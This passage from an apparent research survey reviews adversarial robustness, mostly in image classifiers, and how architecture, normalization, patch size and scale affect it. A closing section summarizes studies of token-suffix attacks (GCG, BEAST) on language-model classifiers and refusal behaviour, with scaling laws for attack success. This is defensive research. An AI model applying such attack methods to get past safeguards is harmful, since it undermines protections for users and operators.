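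The extra loss term penalizes differences between the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. It restores robustness without changing the architecture, which strongly suggests that the main problem is a conflict between two training goals, accuracy on clean images and robustness on attacked ones. Without a term like this, training favours accuracy on clean images.

A weak attack can hide this failure. The fully shared network scored 49.8% under 10-step PGD at 8/255, close to the fully separate network's 51.3%, but only 7.0% under AutoAttack. Xie and Yuille had listed small datasets and perturbation limits of 8/255 as cases where mixed training was safe. The AutoAttack result casts doubt on both exceptions.

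### Removing normalization or limiting it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed the batch normalization layers. Their method, NoFrost, uses a ResNet that keeps training stable by standardizing the weights instead of the units' outputs. They trained it on an equal mix of clean and attacked ImageNet images, with the attack's changes limited to 8/255.

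NoFrost raised clean accuracy to 74.1%, from 59.3% for a ResNet-50 with batch normalization. Robust accuracy rose from 13.6% to 22.5% under PGD, but only from 6.2% to 9.4% under a shortened AutoAttack. Rebuffi and colleagues write that removing batch normalization in this way reduces robustness to stronger attacks.

The comparison also favours NoFrost because the baseline used the same batch normalization for clean and attacked images, which Xie and Yuille had already found harmful. Wang and colleagues did not include a normalized network trained only on attacked images. Their results are good evidence that removing normalization improves clean accuracy in mixed training, but much weaker evidence that it makes networks robust.

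Others keep batch normalization but limit how much it amplifies. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that removing the layers improves robustness but noticeably lowers test accuracy, and proposes adjusting γ to cap their amplification. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) estimates the batch mean and variance differently, which gives the layer a smaller local Lipschitz constant.

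### Is layer normalization better?

Croce and Hein replaced batch normalization with layer normalization late in their conversion of ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt. After adversarial training, ℓ∞ robust accuracy rose from 31.5% to 34.0% and ℓ2 robust accuracy from 37.0% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.6%.

The ℓ∞ gain is only 25 of the 1,000 test images, so it could be noise. The previous step lowered ℓ∞ robustness by 1.8 points, so a 2.5-point change is not unusually large for the sequence.

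The experiment also tested layer normalization only in a network that already had GELU, a patch stem and fewer normalization layers, so switching to layer normalization might have a larger or smaller effect in an unmodified ResNet-50. In Benz and colleagues' tests of ordinarily trained networks, ResNet-50 was about two points less robust with layer normalization than with batch normalization on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but VGG11 was three points more robust with layer normalization on CIFAR-10.

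### Transformers and language models

Recent work on transformers offers only indirect evidence. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found that batch, layer, group and instance normalization all helped ResNets memorize wrong labels. Vision transformers with layer normalization also fitted wrongly labelled data very well. These results fit the idea that normalization helps networks learn weak patterns, but they are about memorizing labels rather than failing under attack.

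No published experiment appears to compare how well otherwise identical language models resist jailbreaks or prompt injection when trained with layer normalization, RMSNorm or no normalization. Such a test looks feasible, since *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) covers both vision transformers and LLaMA. The image results are a poor substitute, because an attacker who replaces whole tokens in the input to a language model can greatly change what enters the first normalization layer before that layer amplifies anything.

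## Does robustness to one attack carry over to others?

Adversarial training usually covers one kind of attack, but an attacker can use another. Networks that do equally well against the trained attack can differ by more than 20 percentage points on unseen ones. Some design changes improve robustness to nearly every attack tested, while others improve it against one attack but reduce it against another.

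### Seven networks under six attacks

Croce and Hein compared seven ImageNet networks adversarially trained only against ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 4/255. They tested each network on 1,000 images, using that attack and five attacks not used in training. The ℓ2 attack had a limit of 2, and the ℓ1 attack had a limit of 75. The ℓ0 attack could change up to 100 pixels, the patch attack could replace a 16-by-16-pixel square, and the frame attack could replace a border two pixels wide.

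| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ (trained) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 | Patch | Frame | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 36.7 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 3.1 |
| Retrained ResNet-50 | 68.9 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 3.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.2 | 38.2 | 20.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 4.1 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20.8 | 11.2 |
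| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 18.7 | 9.2 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 25.8 | 21.4 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 22.2 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 18.7 |

The first ResNet-50 and DeiT-S come from Bai and colleagues, who had found them equally robust to the attack used in training. DeiT-S scored higher than ResNet-50 on both ℓ2 attacks (40.1% vs. 15.6%) and ℓ1 attacks (21.7% vs. 3.1%). Weak testing probably doesn't explain these gaps, since the full AutoAttack lowered the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores by at most 0.3 points.

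The last column gives an upper bound on each network's accuracy against an attacker who can choose among all six attacks. ConvNeXt-T has the highest accuracy against the attack used in training, but only 9.2% against the ℓ1 attack. DeiT-S has its lowest accuracy, 21.4%, against the patch attack. Its upper bound is therefore more than twice that of ConvNeXt-T, although it is 10.6 points less accurate against the attack used in training.

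The true accuracy could be lower than the ceiling, because different attacks may fool the network on different images. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the network still classifies image *i* correctly under attack *j*, and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j c_{ij}\;\le\;\min_j\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{ij}$$

If an attacker can pick the best attack for each image, a network's accuracy can be no higher than its accuracy under the most effective single attack. If one attack fools a network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, this ceiling is 50%, but accuracy against an attacker who can use both is zero. A higher ceiling therefore doesn't prove that DeiT-S is more robust overall.

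The ceiling also depends on which attacks are on the list and how strong they are. Without the ℓ1 attack, ConvNeXt-T's ceiling would rise to 16.4%, while DeiT-S's would stay at 21.4%. The networks came from several training recipes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Twenty architectures under one recipe

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, measured the left side of the inequality directly. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255. The optimizer, augmentation and number of passes were the same for all, though some transformers had a lower learning rate. They then used ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. These are seven of the 20, with AutoAttack for ℓ∞ and PGD for the other two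 norms:

| Network | Design | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | transformer with a shrinking grid | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| ViT | plain transformer | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | patches without attention | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| VGG | CNN | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| WideResNet | CNN | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| PreActResNet | CNN | 45.8% | 18.6% | 16.5% | 15.1% |
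| CvT | transformer with convolutions | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

PreActResNet, a variant of ResNet, had the best ℓ∞ score of all 20 networks but ranked 16th against all the attacks together. Each network's lowest score against a single attack was only 0.5 to 2.7 points above its score against all of them. The gap may be larger for Croce and Hein's networks, because patches and frames could fool them on quite different images.

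Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers often generalize better to unseen attacks, and suggest that attention helps by making weights sparser, with more of them close to zero. Their results give this only modest support. In CoAtNet, a four-stage hybrid, replacing convolution with attention in three stages raised all-attack accuracy only from 27.6% to 30.3%. MLP-Mixer has no attention and fairly dense weights, yet it beat BoTNet, a hybrid with much sparser weights, by 27.4% to 23.2%.

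Patch size had a larger effect. When Liu and colleagues shrank PVTv2's patches from 4×4 pixels to 1×1, ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 38.2% to 46.6% and clean accuracy from 76.0% to 87.5%. But accuracy under ℓ1 attacks fell from 46.1% to 24.8%, and all-attack accuracy fell from 33.5% to 21.1%. With one-pixel patches, PVTv2 had almost the same robustness profile as WideResNet. The architecture family and training recipe stayed the same, so this is a clear case of a design change shifting vulnerability from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 attacks.

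The transformer advantage was smaller on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, ViT led ResNet by 29.2% to 14.3% against all attacks. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues' appendix gives 24.8% for ViT and 20.1% for ResNet-101. They suggest that a larger dataset narrows the gap by helping both designs generalize. But in Croce and Hein's ImageNet tests, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 24.5 points on ℓ2 attacks, while ViT led ResNet-101 by only 2.4 points in Liu and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different recipes and different versions of PGD, so dataset size may not be the main reason.

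The training recipe can also shift vulnerability, and by more than most design changes do. On Imagenette, WideResNet kept 42.5% accuracy against all attacks after training with the shared recipe. Liu and colleagues then added stronger augmentation and increased the attack gradually at the start of training, which they considered closer to the best settings. This raised WideResNet's ℓ∞ accuracy from 46.7% to 59.6% but reduced its all-attack accuracy to 5.7%. PVTv2 improved on both measures with the same change. The architectures' ranking also changed with the dataset. CvT was last on CIFAR-10 but third on Imagenette, while ViT fell from third to 13th.

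In a later benchmark, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), CNNs with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. The benchmark adapted 40 pretrained networks to each of six datasets, tuning the settings for each configuration. After training the networks against ℓ∞ attacks, it tested them with AutoAttack in all three norms and on images with natural changes such as blur and snow. The transformer advantage is therefore not a general rule, at least when developers adapt pretrained networks using little data.

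### Patches and the token grid

An attacker can place a patch that covers exactly one of a ViT's tokens. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compared DeiT-S with a ResNet-50 given the same ordinary training. An adversarial patch covering one of DeiT-S's 196 tokens fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. DeiT-S was the more robust model under natural corruption. When noise, blur or similar damage affected 96 patches, it failed on 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 failed on 18.2%.

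Gu and colleagues explain both results by attention, which can ignore a naturally damaged patch but which an attacker can draw towards a malicious one. Attention turns a score $Z_{ij}$ for each pair of tokens into a share of the total. To weaken the effect of a single patch, they divided the scores by a temperature *T* greater than 1:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

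If one token scores 8 and the other 195 score 0, that token receives 94% of the attention at temperature *T* = 1, but only 22% at *T* = 2. Raising the temperature made DeiT more robust to patches. The attention-free MLP-Mixer was about as robust as ResNet, which also suggests that attention causes the vulnerability to patches.

But the ranking depends on how concentrated the attack is. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed an attack that draws attention to the patch it changes. It left DeiT-S with 6.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 24.0%. They also tested attacks that could change 0.5% of the pixels, about as many as one patch contains. When all the changes were in one patch, DeiT-S scored 7.9% and ResNet-50 24.0%. When the attacker could scatter them across the image, DeiT-S scored 3.6% and ResNet-50 0.2%. The ranking also depended on the attack's strength. DeiT-S did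 better than ResNet-50 when each pixel value in the patch could change by at most 8/255, and worse when it could change by 128/255.

A stronger attack removed most of the gap in robustness to a full patch. Croce and Hein tried 196 positions aligned with the token grid and 169 positions where the patch covered a quarter of each of four tokens. They briefly optimized a patch at every position, then spent much longer on the most promising fifth. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50, though Fu and colleagues had used different test images. Better optimization strengthened the attack even when the patch's position was fixed. In an earlier study, a larger DeiT had kept 13.1% accuracy against a patch in the top left corner, and Croce and Hein reduced this to zero.

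Gu and colleagues found that placing patches at random positions off the grid lowered the attack's success rate against DeiT-S from 61.5% to 47.9%. With Croce and Hein's attack, aligned patches raised DeiT-S's loss more, but patches off the grid also fooled it on every image. Misaligning the patches therefore makes a successful attack harder to find but does not remove the vulnerability.

A finished patch is hard to reuse because it works much less often when it is out of line with the model's token grid. On DeiT-tiny, a patch moved sideways by one pixel succeeded only about 2.5% of the time, while one moved by 16 pixels, the width of one token, succeeded about 29% of the time. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes this sensitivity as a serious problem for real-world attacks, where precise alignment is unlikely.

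These networks all had ordinary training. After adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks, DeiT-S was the most robust to Croce and Hein's patches, with 21.4% accuracy, compared with 14.5% for ResNet-50. Augmentation alone also closed the gap in Bai and colleagues' textured-patch test, so weakness to patches does not seem to be a fixed property of transformers.

### Coarse and fine perturbations

A perturbation, like any image, can be broken down into wave patterns, from coarse (low-frequency) to fine (high-frequency). In tests by Shao and colleagues, ordinary ViTs were more robust than CNNs to the fine part of a perturbation. A ViT that received features from a ResNet instead of raw patches was less robust than a plain ViT to the fine part and more robust to the coarse part. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01, the fine part reduced accuracy to 7.3% for the ViT with ResNet features and 33.4% for the plain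 ViT. Under the coarse part, their accuracies were 79.0% and 55.8%. The complete perturbation left both below 1%, so neither network withstood an attack that could use all frequencies.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that standard attacks put CNNs at a disadvantage because they mostly add fine noise. They built an attack that can change an image's pixels or its wave patterns. If *M* is the strength of each wave and φ its phase, or position, the attacked image is

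$$X'=\mathcal F^{-1}\!\left\{(M\otimes\delta_{\text{mag}})\,e^{\,j(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\right\}+\delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and each δ is a change the attacker can make. The full method also keeps wave strengths and pixel values within their valid ranges. Kim and colleagues made one kind of change at a time and compared networks at equal image quality. Changing pixels worked best against ResNets, while changing phases worked best against ViTs and Swin. At perturbation levels where most attacks succeeded, transformers did at least as well as ResNets against pixel changes but worse against the other two kinds of change. With very small perturbations, ViTs were more robust than ResNets to the pixel attack and about equally robust to the others.

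A DeiT-S trained partly to imitate a CNN behaved more like a ResNet, so training also affects this pattern. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found further evidence of this in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. Coarse patterns alone did almost no damage to ordinary CNNs, but they lowered accuracy in both transformers and adversarially trained CNNs.

It is too simple to say that CNNs fail on fine patterns and transformers on coarse ones. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports that small perturbations that fool ResNet-50 are mostly coarse, while those that fool a ViT cover nearly the whole frequency range. This does not directly contradict the simpler account, because the analysis measured where the perturbation's energy was rather than which part caused the error.

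### Attacks made on another network

An attacker without access to a network can make adversarial images on a different one and hope they fool the target too. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested this with ViTs, ordinary ResNets and BiT models (ResNets with extensive pretraining). With full access, their strongest attacks reduced every ordinarily trained network to 0% accuracy. But images made on one BiT model fooled a large ViT only 5.7% to 15.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Images made on the ViT fooled the BiT model 34.3% to 47.6% of the time.

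This suggests that the networks have different weaknesses, but attention may not be the reason. Transfer was also generally low between BiT models and ordinary ResNets, although both are convolutional. Patch size also affects transfer, which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found to be extremely high between transformers with the same patch size.

Low transfer can also result from a poor attack. Perturbations developed on a CNN with *NAT* (2025) fooled 16 CNNs an average of 84.0% of the time, but seven transformers only 25.0%. When the attacker had 40 attempts, the average for transformers rose to 53.5%. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) greatly improved transfer from ViTs by ignoring gradients through attention and changing only some patches at each step. It concludes that CNNs and transformers may be less different than low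 transfer suggests.

Mahmood and colleagues also combined a ViT with a BiT model, so that an attacker would have to fool both. This worked well against attackers without access to the weights, but an attacker with full access could fool both networks by blending their gradients. Combining architectures therefore made attacks harder without removing the underlying errors.

Adversarial training seems to make networks' remaining weaknesses more similar. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 CNNs and ViTs and tested how well attacks transferred among some of them, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. Adversarially trained targets averaged 48.1% accuracy on attack images crafted on ordinary networks, but only 13.2% on those crafted on other adversarially trained networks. Attacks crafted on adversarially trained networks also transferred better between CNNs and ViTs. This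 fits Ilyas and colleagues' account if adversarial training makes networks rely on the same robust features. But 16/255 is four times the usual ImageNet limit, and large enough to damage features that a smaller perturbation would leave intact.

### Trade-offs and net gains

The table compares Croce and Hein's networks column by column, giving the change in percentage points from the first network to the second. It shows which gains in one column come with losses in another.

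| Comparison | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 | Patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained ResNet-50 to modified ResNet-50 | +1.0 | +7.3 | +15.1 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +0.8 | −3.5 |
| Modified ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T | +0.8 | +2.2 | −3.7 | −2.0 | +1.9 | +4.8 | −2.1 |
| ResNet-50 to DeiT-S | −1.8 | −1.1 | +24.5 | +18.6 | +18.8 | +6.9 | +6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T to XCiT-S | +2.1 | −4.5 | +14.7 | +13.0 | +4.4 | −3.2 | +2.9 |

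With 1,000 images, a difference of less than about four points could easily be noise. The modified ResNet-50 is therefore close to a net gain, since it improves greatly against four attacks and loses slightly against one. This comparison is also the best controlled, because Croce and Hein trained both versions with nearly the same recipe and both use GELU. The main changes were depth-wise filters and a patch stem, which had already improved ℓ2 robustness in their step-by-step tests.

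The gains of DeiT-S over ResNet-50 are larger and come with almost no loss of robustness to the trained attack, but the two networks had different optimizers and augmentation, so some of the gain could come from training. WideResNet's collapse on Imagenette shows how strongly a training recipe can affect robustness to unseen attacks. Moving from ConvNeXt-T to XCiT-S looks more like a trade-off, since XCiT-S is more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks but probably less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. PVTv2's smaller patches are a trade-off in the opposite direction, so a developer who tested only the trained attack would have mistaken them for an improvement.

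## Are larger models harder to attack?

The networks in these comparisons often differ in size as well as design. Size covers several things that tend to grow together: number of weights, width, depth, training data, and training computation. Larger image classifiers are usually more robust after adversarial training, but the gains shrink quickly as size increases, and extra data can help more than extra weights. Without safety training, larger language models are more robust on some tasks but not on others.

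### Why adversarial training needs capacity

Mądry and colleagues explain the need for large networks geometrically. In ordinary training, a network only has to separate the training images, and a simple boundary may be enough. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each image becomes the centre of a box containing all its permitted alterations, and the boundary has to avoid every box. That takes a more complicated boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent.

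"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether larger networks are harder to attack by training a small CNN on MNIST and repeatedly doubling its size. The first network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters. Small networks that classified digits accurately after ordinary training assigned every image to the same class when trained against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. No attack can change that answer, but it is wrong for about nine digits in ten. As the networks grew, their loss on attacked images fell.

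Larger networks also resisted single-step attacks better after ordinary training, though that is weak evidence of robustness. The experiments show that adversarial training requires a network of some minimum size, but not how much a network gains from being much larger than that.

### Does extra width help?

The WideResNet is the standard test network for this question. WideResNet-34-10, for example, has 34 layers and a widening factor of 10, meaning ten times as many channels as the basic version. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) split robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify the unaltered image correctly, and its answer must be stable, so that no permitted perturbation changes it.

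They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with a loss that treats the two requirements separately:

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\max_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big]$$

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images and the second penalizes any increase in loss under attack. A larger λ puts more weight on stability, and λ = 1 gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The results below come from a variant called TRADES, which measures the second term slightly differently. The attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255, and each result is an average of three runs.

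| Widening factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stable answers | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 18 | 70.1% | 74.6% | 47.0% |
| 5 | 18 | 80.0% | 73.8% | 55.4% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

Wider networks give fewer stable answers at either value of λ. Robust accuracy still rises between widths 1 and 5 because the wider networks classify many more clean images correctly. Between widths 5 and 10, it rises by a point with λ = 18, but with λ = 6, the usual setting, the difference is within the variation between runs.

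Researchers had tuned λ on small networks and reused it on large ones, which hid part of the benefit of width. The best λ was 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. With suitable tuning and extra training data, increasing the width of another WideResNet from 10 to 20 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.0% to 61.8%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also prove that the local Lipschitz constant of a fully connected network is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$, where *m* is the width and *H* the depth. A trained network can satisfy both this upper bound, which grows with network size, and the law of Bubeck and Sellke, under which more weights permit a smoother fit. The law gives a minimum Lipschitz constant for networks that fit noisy data, while the upper bound applies to networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values.

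### The distribution of layers

A WideResNet has three stages, each with a lower spatial resolution than the one before. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of each stage in WideResNet-34-10. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks of layers and adversarially trained all 125 resulting networks on CIFAR-10.

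Some networks with about 20 million weights were more robust than others with over 80 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about six points. The most robust of the 125 networks had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages. It had about half the weights of the standard network, which has five blocks in each stage and ranked 45th. Picking the best of 125 exaggerates its lead, but all of the top five had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

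Narrowing the last stage worked too, while removing it altogether cost two points. Huang, Wang and colleagues then kept the proportions of a network with a narrow last stage and changed only its overall width:

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17.1 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 68.1 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

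The first fourfold increase added 3.2 points and the last added 0.4. Data made a much larger difference. Under AutoAttack, a conventional WideResNet with 66 million weights scored 51.8% when trained with TRADES, and 61.0% when trained with 500,000 extra images and a method designed to use them. Redistributing its width added 1.6 points to the first score and 0.6 to the second.

*RobArch* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a four-stage ResNet-50, where the best arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks. The width settings that worked best individually made the network less robust when combined, so dimensions also interact, as Croce and Hein found with GELU and the stem.

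In the largest of these studies, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Huang, Lu and colleagues examined more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks, including 343 combinations of stage depths and 512 of stage widths. They found no substantial correlation between total depth or width and robustness, because much depended on where the extra layers and channels went. For a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones.

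They express the best balance as a 7:3 ratio of the total number of blocks in the three stages to the sum of the stages' widening factors. WideResNet-70-16 has 33 blocks and widening factors that add up to 48, so blocks make up only 41% of the combined total. Robustness peaked when blocks made up about 70% and fell rapidly beyond that. The ratio depends on how WideResNets count width, so it doesn't transfer directly to other designs.

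Huang, Lu and colleagues combined this rule with a redesigned block to build networks called RobustResNets. The table compares these with WideResNets that need similar computation per image. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| WideResNet | Weights | Robust accuracy | RobustResNet | Weights | Robust accuracy |
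|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-10 | 37 million | 51.7% | A1 | 19 million | 54.4% |
| 34-12 | 67 million | 52.0% | A2 | 39 million | 55.5% |
| 46-14 | 128 million | 52.6% | A3 | 76 million | 55.8% |
| 70-16 | 267 million | 52.8% | A4 | 147 million | 56.3% |

Increasing the WideResNet's weights sevenfold adds 1.1 points. Switching from the smallest WideResNet to the smallest RobustResNet adds 2.7 points with about half the weights. Architecture matters more than size under this training recipe, although the fixed training set of 50,000 images may be too small for large networks.

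### Scaling data and weights together

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated the effects of data and size separately. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted a formula for the loss. For synthetic images of perfect quality, it reduces to

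$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of different training images. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other constants come from the fit. Enlarging the network reduces only the term that contains *N*, so with a fixed training set the loss can never fall below $B/D^{\beta}+E$, and adding weights helps less and less. Lower-quality synthetic images raise both *B* and *E*.

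According to the fit, a developer with ten times the computation should use about 3.0 times as many weights and 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder, a WideResNet with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images, using the same amount of computation. The smaller network scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger one.

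With more computation, researchers trained WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images and reached 73.7% accuracy under attack, three points above the previous record. But their formula predicts that further gains will be slow and level off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since all their experiments together used a little over $10^{22}$ operations. The formula also describes only WideResNets trained in one way. A different architecture could have different constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will require better architectures and more efficient training.

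### Can people pass the same test?

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Three members of their team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network, and on average got about 64% right. Assuming they would classify all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

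They judged 727 of the images invalid. Some had no recognizable object, and in others the attack had created a convincing picture of another class. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. One depends on a long extrapolation, and the other on three people and the assumption that they would make no mistakes on the remaining 7,371 images. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their score further. But the invalid images do reveal a problem with the threat model, which assumes that changes within 8/255 leave the correct answer unchanged. When they don't, the original label is wrong regardless of the network's architecture or training.

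### Records since 2024

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 WideResNet as first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 98 models from that ranking, all published between 2018 and 2024. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 75.0% for a vision transformer, only 1.3 points higher than the WideResNet.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares the robustness of 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It reports that a tenfold increase in model size lowered the failure rate by 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by 3.2%. The tests used random noise, masks, manipulated objects, corruptions such as blur, and changes of style, so they provide little evidence about attackers who can use a network's gradients. The models also differed in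 training method, and some trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets were more robust than others trained on far more images.

### Language models without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic study of how size affects robustness in language models. They tested two families of models that, unlike mixture-of-experts models, apply all their weights to every token. The ten Pythia models range from 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights. Their developers trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens of text, which makes them especially useful for isolating the effect of size. The Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 to 14 billion weights and are more capable, but their developers disclosed less about the training.

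Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and training them on 20,000 examples of each task. The six tasks were to recognize spam, judge whether a film review was positive, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and decide which of two words was longer. Only the Pythia models did the last two. A seventh task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests.

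All three attacks added a few tokens to the input. RandomToken tried tokens at random. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) used the model's gradients to find promising replacements for the added tokens, and BEAST added tokens one at a time while keeping several candidate sequences. The attack success rate counted only inputs that the model had handled correctly before the attack, so a large model's higher clean accuracy did not by itself make it look more robust.

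On film reviews, GCG succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same number of attack steps worked better against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference in comparing word lengths. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger models were somewhat harder to attack on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam, and size had no clear benefit on helpfulness.

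All the Pythia models share the same architecture and pretraining data, so neither explains why size helped on one task and not on another. Clean accuracy may be part of the reason. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose from 86.1% to 95.5% on film reviews but only from 98.0% to 99.0% on spam. However, it stayed at 60.9% on helpfulness, and on word lengths it rose by over eight points without any gain in robustness. Better clean accuracy therefore does not reliably indicate better robustness.

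Extra effort by the attacker had a much more regular effect. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. Ten times the computation would raise this to about 9% if *a* is 1, but only to about 3% if *a* is 0.5. Larger models usually had a smaller *a*, though not on every task. Each attack step also took more computation against a larger model, because the attacker had to run that model. Some of the protection from size therefore comes from increasing the computation an attack needs rather than from reducing the number of inputs that fool the model.

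### Fewer examples, more computation

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the classifiers. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

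Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more computation overall. The computation per example grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights would have to learn from one-hundredth as many examples to use the same total, and the larger models didn't reduce the number of examples by that much.

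Comparing models by training round also favours the larger ones, because their training attacks strengthened in fewer rounds. The training attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over each model's full schedule, which lasted five rounds for the largest Pythia model and 60 for the smallest. By the fifth round, the largest model was training on 64-step attacks and the smallest on attacks of about 13 steps. The larger models may seem to learn faster partly because they trained on stronger examples.

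Adversarial training protected larger models against a wider range of unseen attacks, but not against all of them. Training against GCG made models of all sizes more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker placed the added tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, training did not reliably protect any model, though Howe and colleagues ran that test only once per model because it took a lot of compute.

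### The slope of attack against defence

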